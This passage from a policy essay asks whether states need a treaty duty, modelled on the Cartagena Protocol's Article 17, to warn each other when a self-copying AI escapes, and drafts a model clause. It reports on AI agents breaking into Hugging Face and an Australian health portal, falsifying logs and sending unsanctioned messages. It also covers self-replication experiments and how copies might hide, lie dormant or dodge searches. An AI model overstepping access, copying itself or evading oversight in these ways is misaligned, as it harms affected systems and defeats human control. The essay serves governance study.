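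- **November:** The Commission asked both companies for more. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January.

The Commission has not confirmed the Bloomberg report. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings and finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide sales.

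A regulator may learn little from an incident report. In November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had reported, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and which parts of the EU they had affected. A neighbouring government that received only the original report would have known even less.

### What Washington has asked for

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new task force on advanced AI then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

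The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reports to the federal government. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Congress has not passed a law making the White House's demand binding, so a company that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure but not a fine. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies still decide how, when and what to report.

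### When one government must tell another

Suppose a Californian company's model copies itself to a server in Brazil, and the company finds out the same day. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it should probably tell the AI Office in Brussels within five days. It might have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services too, if the model used deception. The company might also tell the White House.

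None of these offices would then have a duty under AI law to tell Brazil. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but its law does not provide for sending them to a foreign government. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects its confidentiality. Even then, the Commission does not have to share it.

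The EU is a partial exception. Under NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, companies in important sectors must warn their national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities must inform the others affected. So if an escaped model disrupted power companies in Denmark and Sweden, Denmark would have to tell Sweden. But this duty starts when a victim notices an attack, not when a developer loses a model, so a copy that sat on a Danish server without disrupting anything would not trigger it. The duty also covers only EU members.

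The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to a general treaty duty to notify other states. Its parties must exchange useful information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. However, they only have to do so "as appropriate", and the convention sets no deadline for emergencies.

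States can also use a United Nations directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which has operated since 2024 and includes more than 100 countries. It serves roughly the same purpose as the register of contact points for modified organisms, but states don't have to join the directory or use it to contact one another.

So no rule made for AI requires a state to warn other states in general of an escape. Customary law may require a government to warn of a serious danger it knows about, but no court has applied that duty to software.

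### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Neither government appears to have published a text that defines an incident, names the offices at each end of the channel or requires either side to use it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December.

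A channel between two governments can be useful even if neither has a duty to use it. If an American model began attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Both governments have an interest in making that call. They have less interest when the escape is embarrassing and the other side has not noticed it, which is when a duty to notify matters most. The channel also doesn't warn other countries the escaped model might reach.

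### Wider arrangements

The European Union wants a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. No agreement has followed.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders in an open letter to support it. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot make binding rules for them. If Canada has a similar body in mind, the board could collect and circulate warnings, but governments would probably remain free to withhold them.

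Many governments would have little information about an AI escape to pass on to other states. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks with each other. Since it relied on public information, it may have missed confidential channels between governments.

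### A test for escalating incidents internationally

The most detailed proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response comes from Gomez and colleagues. They asked whether the rules for reporting incidents would catch the cases they are meant to catch. To find out, they built a framework from existing AI laws and from rules for health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, starting with 27 possible considerations and ending with eight criteria. An assessor takes them in order:

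1. **AI's role.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, as it often does for military uses? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights left the developer's possession? Has the developer lost control? A single "yes" is enough to escalate, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
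4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two of five levels, "severe" or "catastrophic"?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident take international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
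8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. It applies when the third criterion is met, or when severe harm spreads across borders. "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer support, for instance after a near miss. "Discard" means that no international response is needed.

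The team then applied the framework to ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
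| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
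| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles written with AI | Escalate |
| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. It worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. Neither the Grok images nor the distress among ChatGPT users reached "severe" in any single category of harm, but the team classed both as "escalate" after grouping the events together. That outcome seems to depend partly on the assessors' judgement, and the paper acknowledges that others might have decided differently.

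The test has a bigger weakness here, which is that none of the ten incidents was an AI escape, and none involved stolen weights or a model copying itself. The coding agent incident came closest, but it qualified only for an alert. Nobody had identified who was running the agent or which model it used, so it would have been hard to establish whether a developer had lost control of anything. The Chinese espionage case did trigger the rule for immediate escalation, although the published list of conditions does not obviously cover it.

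### Why waiting for harm misses cases

The paper's most useful finding for a notification duty is that the party that discovers an escape may not be the one that sees the harm. A developer may find that its weights have been stolen but not know what the thief does with them. A hospital abroad may suffer an attack without knowing that an escaped model was behind it. If the legal definition of a notifiable incident requires confirmed harm, neither the developer nor the hospital can tell that the incident meets it.

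Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the event and its results. An escaped model that is still copying itself would easily meet the first and third. The second is more debatable, because some copies would soon run out of money or computing power. The proposal therefore puts weight theft and loss of control on a fixed list, much as the health rules do with smallpox, so that officials need not estimate the danger of each case. The practical reason, Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, is that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it.

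A fixed list still needs clear terms. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were running on OpenAI's own machines and the company could stop them, but for several days it did not know that it needed to. The incident called for an immediate international response if "loss of control" includes not knowing that a model needs to be stopped, but not if the term only means being unable to stop it.

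The paper identifies three further weaknesses in the current laws. First, they treat each incident separately, so a developer could count a dozen small break-ins with the same cause as a dozen minor events. Second, some thresholds are hard to apply quickly or exclude too much. An engineer cannot easily tell whether a model has infringed EU duties on fundamental rights, while California's thresholds of 50 people or a billion dollars exclude many serious incidents. Third, the laws cover distinct events, so they miss harm that continues at a steady rate. The paper suggests the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms as a better model for thresholds. Those rules use several measurable tests, including whether an incident has affected more than 100,000 clients or at least two member states.

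They also argue for compulsory reporting, having found that developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. The criteria would help an official who already has the facts decide whom to involve, but by themselves they don't oblige a company to supply those facts or a government to pass them on.

### Plans for responding to a loss of control

Other proposals concern what governments should do once they know of an escape. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no agreement among governments and developers on the best warning signs. It recommends a shared definition, closer international coordination and protected channels for developers'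 employees to raise the alarm. On mandatory reporting, it recommends only that governments "consider" it. The report predates the California law and the incidents of 2026, but the problem remains, because the laws passed so far define what a company must report but not when governments should treat a report as an emergency.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from a more extreme case, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Where it is still possible, the right response depends on whether the AI is working against its controllers:

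- If it is, governments should escalate deliberately. They would begin with closer monitoring and isolation, then cut off networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down power supplies despite catastrophic side effects.
- If control has been lost by accident, for instance because many agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, governments should rely on automatic circuit-breakers prepared in advance, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market.

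Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart after emergency containment measures end. A warning to other states would therefore have to include a way to recognise a copy, as with the escaped trout.

The plan depends on a coordinated international response from its middle stage onwards. If copies are running on servers in five countries, no government can switch them all off by itself without violating the others' sovereignty. Yet the plan deliberately sets aside detection, verification and geopolitics, and it doesn't explain how the other four governments would find out once one of them knows about the copies.

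In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international body before they began, and could request inspections if they suspected a violation. These reports would cover planned training, and the draft does not appear to require governments to warn other states about an escape. That omission makes sense if the ban works, since no dangerously powerful model should then exist. But a government that broke the ban and lost control of the resulting model would have a strong reason to hide the escape.

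## Does the case for notification carry over to self-copying AI

A rule like Article 17 for AI escapes would make sense if six things were true:

1. Investigators can say when and where an escape happened.
2. The state of origin will learn of it.
3. That state can tell which other states are at risk.
4. The states it warns can do something useful.
5. A warning does more good than harm.
6. The duty can begin before anyone suffers harm without setting off a flood of alarms.

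Modified organisms do not fully meet these conditions either, since governments have rarely noticed accidental crossings, let alone reported them. An escaped modified fish is therefore the useful comparison for self-copying AI, because it would be unfair to hold software to a stricter standard than organisms.

### How an escaped model differs from an escaped fish

| | Fish | AI system | Effect on the case for a duty |
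|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes months to breed and has to swim | Can set up a copy in another country within an hour | Weakens it, because a warning may come too late |
| Copying | Offspring vary | A copied file is identical to the original | Strengthens it, because one test can recognise every exact copy |
| Evasion | Does not know that anyone is looking for it | May hide, falsify records or lie dormant | Weakens it |
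| Needs | Feeds itself | Needs chips, electricity and a network that somebody owns | Strengthens it, because the owner can search and cut it off |
| Remote shutdown | Impossible | The machine's owner can often switch it off from a desk | Strengthens it |

Remote shutdown could do more than it does now. Gruetzemacher lists several measures that would help people regain control, including hardware that runs an autonomous system only with cryptographic authorisation. If data-centre chips worked that way, an escaped copy would stop when its authorisation lapsed, even if nobody knew where it was.

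The two strengths that depend on hardware may not last. In the Palisade experiments, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the smaller models ran on a single data-centre chip, and the paper predicts that similar models will fit on consumer machines. Far more people own home computers than data centres, and most of those people would not know how to spot a self-copying model.

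### Dating and placing an escape

Software escapes look easier to date than fish escapes. Computers record when a program starts, often to the second, whereas a fish farmer who finds a torn net may have to guess which night it tore.

However, an AI system is not a single object. The law article *How to Count AIs* points out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split, merge and swarm, and that a "single" agent often consists of several instances built on different models. It can also be hard to say when an incident began. An investigator could reasonably date the start of the Hugging Face incident to any of three events reported by OpenAI, whose agents had reached the internet by 26 May, took over an internal software service on 26 June, and found a new way to the internet on 8 July.

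A single copy is still enough to trigger a duty to warn if it is running where the developer did not authorise it and the developer cannot stop it, even if nobody can trace how all the copies are related. The log usually records when that copy started, unless an agent has falsified it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in small ways.

It is harder to say which state must notify others when an AI escapes. Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in a rented data centre in Norway, and the model copies itself to Brazil. Article 17 places the duty to notify on the state with jurisdiction over the release, which here seems to be Norway. But the engineers who understand the model are in Canada. The biosafety negotiators faced the same difficulty with their hypothetical shipwreck, where the state that knew most about the organism had no duty to warn. An AI rule should bind both the state where the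 developer is based and the state where the model was running.

### Who finds out first

The state of origin will usually learn of an escape only if the company reports it, and the company may not know about it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

OpenAI had already missed a chance to prevent the attack. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a hacking exercise but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, the two companies compared findings and discovered that their investigations involved the same stolen credentials.

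Notification took much longer in the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent broke into the health statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

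Outsiders found other incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company stayed quiet about that episode for weeks. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported in September that six groups of independent investigators had traced unsanctioned messages by OpenAI's agents to more than ten further websites. A company may also tell the public without telling its government. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company's reply to earlier questions had not named any government agency it had informed.

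Future cases could be even harder to detect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how copies that a company believes it has shut down could keep running unsupervised. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their source or recover from them.

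Biosafety has the same weakness. In 2014, Ecoropa told the Protocol's Parties that a country must be able to detect modified organisms before it can respond to their spread. The usual remedy is better detection, and there is more scope for that with software because records of its activity can be searched later. OpenAI found the Australian breach nearly two months after it happened by searching records of billions of runs, whereas there is no such record of the fish that pass through a river.

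Still, this is the weakest of the six premises. It is untrue of many incidents so far, and a treaty between states cannot make it true by itself. Domestic law would have to require reports from developers and from the cloud companies whose machines a copy might use. A government should also have to act on credible information from outsiders, so that it cannot avoid the duty to notify by waiting for the company to report.

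### Which states to warn

Trout that escape down a river reach a known country, but an AI that copies itself over the internet could reach almost any country. In one of Palisade's tests, a model started on a server in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared the machines and the route, so the test mainly shows how fast copies can travel.

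The largest model in these experiments is 119 gigabytes. A link of the kind that joins large data centres, at 100 gigabits per second, could carry it in about ten seconds. A list of states at risk could be out of date by the time officials had agreed on it.

The state of origin can avoid this problem by warning every state. Sending an electronic message to 190 contact points takes hardly more effort than sending it to three. The state of origin should also call any state where the logs show a copy or an attempted copy, and give it more detail.

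Palisade notes that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have chips suitable for hosting a self-copying AI, and thinks that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to its spread. Many of these chips belong to a few large cloud companies, so a government might reach more of the likely hosts by warning those companies than by warning neighbouring states. The third premise is false if it requires a list of threatened states, as Article 17 assumes, but the duty to notify can work without one.

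### What a warned government can do

Palisade's copies each took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and governments are slower than that to read a notification. OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, in what Information Age calls a "daily sweep". In that time, a chain of copies at Palisade's slowest pace could have made 35 more hops.

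The agency began checking the report after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Even then, according to Fortune, ministers were not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

Yet the warning led the government to close the portal and move the data to more secure systems, which it had no reason to do before. A phone line answered at night would have saved the first day and a half, but most of the nine days passed after staff had found the email, while they checked the flaw and reported it to their superiors.

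After a true escape, a warned state could do more. It could ask cloud companies to look for the model's files, check accounts that suddenly use a lot of computing power, and switch off any copies they find. It could also tell people to install a patch, which would close each patched machine to that method of entry, whereas a net across one river doesn't protect the next river.

The searches would produce false leads, because large file transfers and busy chips are routine in AI work. Copies might also survive the searches and, as Gruetzemacher warns, restart once the emergency measures end.

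*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to judge each case, and it would require a register entry for every copy. Software controlling the parent agent would not pass on the actions of an unregistered copy, and registered agents could be required to report any unregistered ones they encountered. This could help with agents that trade or sign contracts through systems that check the register, but it would do little about a copy that no longer used those systems.

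A government can generally do more about an AI copy on a known server than about fish in a flooded river. How much it can do depends on a good description of the copy and on someone reading the warning in time.

### When a warning backfires

A warning can expose the weakness that an agent used. OpenAI told Australia about the flaw in its portal, and anyone else who read that message before the portal closed might have exploited it. Security researchers usually tell the owner privately and publish once there is a fix. An AI rule should require the same sequence, which would depart from Article 17 and its public registry.

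A modified fish can't react to a notice in the Biosafety Clearing-House, but an AI agent with internet access could find a public warning about itself and move, or stop running until the search ended. This is another reason to keep the first notice private. A message to 190 governments will probably leak, but even a day's head start could help the searchers.

Rivalry between states is a harder problem. A notice can leave out how the company built its model, but it has to include the copy's location. If the United States told China that a copy of an American company's best model was running on a server in Shanghai, Chinese officials might keep the weights instead of deleting them. The American government would be tempted to say nothing to China and ask the server's owner to wipe the disk. The only argument for notifying China anyway is that silence leaves the copy running, and Chinese officials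 may find it themselves and take it for an attack. That might persuade a government if the model was dangerous enough, but governments probably wouldn't report a copy of a valuable and fairly harmless one.

Punishment could discourage reporting too. After OpenAI's email, Australia opened an inquiry that would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, Fortune reports. A cautious lawyer elsewhere might conclude that it is better not to send such emails. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the timing and manner of the notice, complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified Australia in an unacceptable way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the EU Code encourages companies to share information quickly by combining fixed deadlines with a promise not to treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.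 The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could avoid punishment for recklessness by reporting it promptly.

If the first stage of notification is private, a warning about a dangerous system probably does more good than harm, unless the system is a valuable model that has landed in a rival's territory.

### Alarms before harm

AI agents often overstep their limits. If a government had to notify other states every time, officials would soon stop reading the notices. Gomez and colleagues describe the same risk with harms that never stop, since the trigger for escalation is always met and escalation becomes meaningless.

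A narrow trigger avoids too many notifications. If the duty applied only when a copy was running outside its developer's systems and the developer could not stop it without help, none of the known incidents of 2026 would have required notification, as far as anyone has established.

But then Australia would have received no warning, because the agent that entered its portal never left OpenAI's machines. An AI rule therefore needs a second, lighter duty under which the state of origin must notify only the affected state when a system gets into a computer there without permission. On a rough count of publicly known cases in 2026, this duty would have led to fewer than two warnings a month.

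The duty to notify should not depend on anyone's intentions. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and they note that the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Similarly, a self-copying AI needs much the same response whether a thief or the model itself started the copy. Leaving out intent would also save AI regulators from arguing over what "inadvertently" means.

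Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of loss of control and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative", because the two studies that tested it pointed in opposite directions. Some would say this makes any duty to notify premature. However, the review covered systems available up to mid-2025, and Palisade's experiments came later. Until someone has to use the duty, keeping it would also cost little beyond staffing the phones.

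### A notice for an invented escape

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Monday, an unreleased model copies itself from a Canadian company's servers to a rented machine in Iceland, using a stolen cloud account. The company notices the large transfer at 11:00. By then the copy has started another copy in Brazil. The Icelandic host shuts down its machine, but the Brazilian host doesn't answer. The Icelandic machine's log shows connections to 11 other machines in six countries, but it ends at 09:40. The company calls the Canadian government at noon.

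Here is how an official might complete the five items in Article 17(3), which the CBD Secretariat publishes with the rest of the Protocol.

| Item | Draft entry | Can the official complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Estimated quantities, and characteristics | At least one copy, in Brazil. The model needs two data-centre chips and 120 gigabytes of storage. It is good at finding software flaws. | **Not the quantity.** There is no upper estimate. |
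| (b) Circumstances, date and use in the state of origin | First copy at 02:10 on Monday, through a stolen account. The company used the model only for internal research. | Yes |
| (c) Possible harm, and ways to manage the risk | Switch off the Brazilian machine, check the 11 others and block the stolen account. | **Not the harm.** Nobody knows what the copy is doing. |
| (d) Other relevant information | A digital fingerprint of the model's file, and test questions that help to identify an altered copy. | Yes, but not safely in public |
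| (e) Contact | The company's security desk and a government duty officer, both available day and night. | Yes |

The fish farm in the earlier example could set an upper limit on the number of escaped fish by counting the missing trout. When an AI copies itself, the original stays where it was, so the company has nothing missing to count. Checking its own servers won't show whether there is one copy outside or fifty.

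The missing harm estimate matters even more because Article 17 applies only if significant harm is likely, and Canada could not show that it was. A government that wanted to keep quiet would have a defensible legal reason to do so when a warning would be most useful.

The fingerprint in item (d) is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Every exact copy has the same code, so a cloud company can search for it automatically. But changing a single number in the weights changes the code completely. The search would miss a copy that had compressed or retrained itself, and investigators would have to rely on the test questions, which are slower and less certain.

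### What a delay could cost

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that one copy escapes and the number of copies doubles every day, so that there are 2ᵗ copies after *t* days.

| Time before anyone acts | Copies | A law with this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | International Health Regulations, after assessment |
| 72 hours | 8 | New York's AI law |
| 5 days | 32 | EU Code of Practice, for copied weights |
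| 15 days | 32,768 | California's AI law, in most cases |

Daily doubling is slow compared with the rate in Palisade's laboratory, but it may be very fast for the open internet. Hardware would also limit the spread. If each copy needed two data-centre chips, 32,768 copies would need 65,536 chips. At two dollars an hour per chip, that comes to about 3.1 million dollars a day, a charge that someone would surely question. The number of copies also depends heavily on the assumed rate. If they doubled every two days, there would be about 181 after 15 days, rather than 32,768.

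Despite these doubts, a day of warning still matters more early in the spread than later. A few phone calls may be enough to deal with two copies, but dealing with a few hundred in a dozen countries requires several governments to act together.

### What an AI version would have to change

| | Article 17 | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border, if significant harm is likely | A copy running beyond its developer's control, or a break-in abroad, with no need to show harm |
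| Clock | "As soon as" the Party knows | 24 hours from the company's discovery |
| Recipients | States at risk and a public registry | Every state for an escape, one state for a break-in, in private at first |
| Contents | Five items that a notice "should" include | Known copies, how to recognise and stop them, and an open statement of what is unknown |
| Independent verification | None | Questions that the state of origin must answer, and outside access to the records |

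The 24-hour limit has to start with the company and cover both its notice to its government and the government's notice to other states. If each had its own 24 hours, two days would pass, and by then there would be four copies in the illustration. Splitting one day between them is demanding but possible, since the first notice can be very short.

Verification matters because the state of origin would otherwise judge its own conduct, and might repeat what the company told it. OpenAI and Hugging Face established what had happened by comparing their findings. States could do the same if the developer had to preserve its logs and let independent experts see them.

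A model clause might read:

> 1. A "copy" is an AI model's weights, exact or altered, with the software needed to run them. An "escape" occurs when a copy runs where its developer has not authorised it and the developer cannot stop it without help.
> 2. A state shall give notice, without waiting for harm, when it knows or has credible information that a system developed or run under its jurisdiction (a) has escaped, whatever the cause, or (b) has entered a computer in another state without permission.
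> 3. Each state shall require developers and providers of computing power to report such events to it within 12 hours of discovery. The state shall give notice within 12 hours of learning of an event and update the notice daily until the event is over.
> 4. Notice of an escape shall go to every state. Notice of an entry shall go to the state concerned. Each state shall staff a contact point at all hours. Recipients shall keep the notice confidential until the weakness is closed, but for no more than 60 days.
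> 5. The notice shall give the known times, places and number of copies, explain how to recognise and stop them, state what is unknown and name a contact. The state of origin shall consult any affected state that asks.
> 6. A state that suspects an event under paragraph 2 may question the state of origin, which shall reply within 24 hours. Independent experts may then examine the developer's records, which the developer shall preserve.
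> 7. Giving notice is not an admission of fault.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica on other machines "without human supervision". The clause's definition of a copy draws on this but omits the quoted words so that it also covers a stolen model.

People would argue over what counts as "discovery". OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity on 27 June but did not understand what it meant. If discovery requires full understanding, a company gains time by investigating slowly, so the word should cover an alert that a competent team would have followed up.

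Paragraph 3 would often fail for open models. Their developers do not know who is running them, and no cloud company could report a copy running on a stolen office computer. Governments would probably also insist on an exception for military systems, which may be among the most dangerous to lose.

Paragraph 6 would be the hardest to agree on. It gives outsiders access to a company's records when a foreign government requests it, and Brazil's milder proposal for investigations failed in the biosafety talks. If negotiators had to drop part of the paragraph, they should keep the duty to reply within 24 hours, because a state that has answered falsely is in a worse position than one that never had to answer.

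### Could companies or cybersecurity teams do this instead?

There is a good case for leaving diplomats out of notification. Companies usually have the facts first, and every office between them and the victim adds delay. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on the day it found it, without any treaty. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify their own government within 24 hours, using emergency phone lines like the American nuclear regulator's, and that the government then coordinate containment. One country can set up such a system without waiting for 190 others to agree.

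But few countries have done so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty had no reporting duty of their own. It also argues that a duty is unenforceable unless it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, how long the company has and what happens if the company fails to report. The model clause above falls short on the last point, as do most treaties of this kind. And a company's report goes to its home government, which may have its own reasons not to pass it on.

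Cybersecurity channels are a stronger alternative. Most countries have a national computer emergency team, and many belong to networks such as FIRST, which is worldwide, and APCERT, which covers Asia and the Pacific. These teams are used to handling security flaws in confidence and responding to attacks before anyone knows who is responsible. Their job already includes much of what a state would do about an escaped model, such as patching systems and isolating machines. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats membership of these networks as a sign that a country can exchange information about AI risks, along with joint notices and exercises that include AI scenarios.

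These networks rely mainly on voluntary cooperation, though, so a team can keep quiet if its government prefers. Their staff may also not recognise a model that is running on a rented server if it pays its bills and attacks no one.

It makes sense to start with what could work soonest. Governments could require companies to report escapes and break-ins, and use the emergency teams to pass the warnings abroad. That would have helped Australia at least as much as a treaty, since it needed an earlier message sent to the right people. A duty between states would add something in the fewer cases where a company rule does not help: when a government learns of an escape through its intelligence services, when the laboratory belongs to the state, or when officials would rather protect a national champion than warn a rival. If no warning came, the affected state could at least say that a promise had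 been broken.
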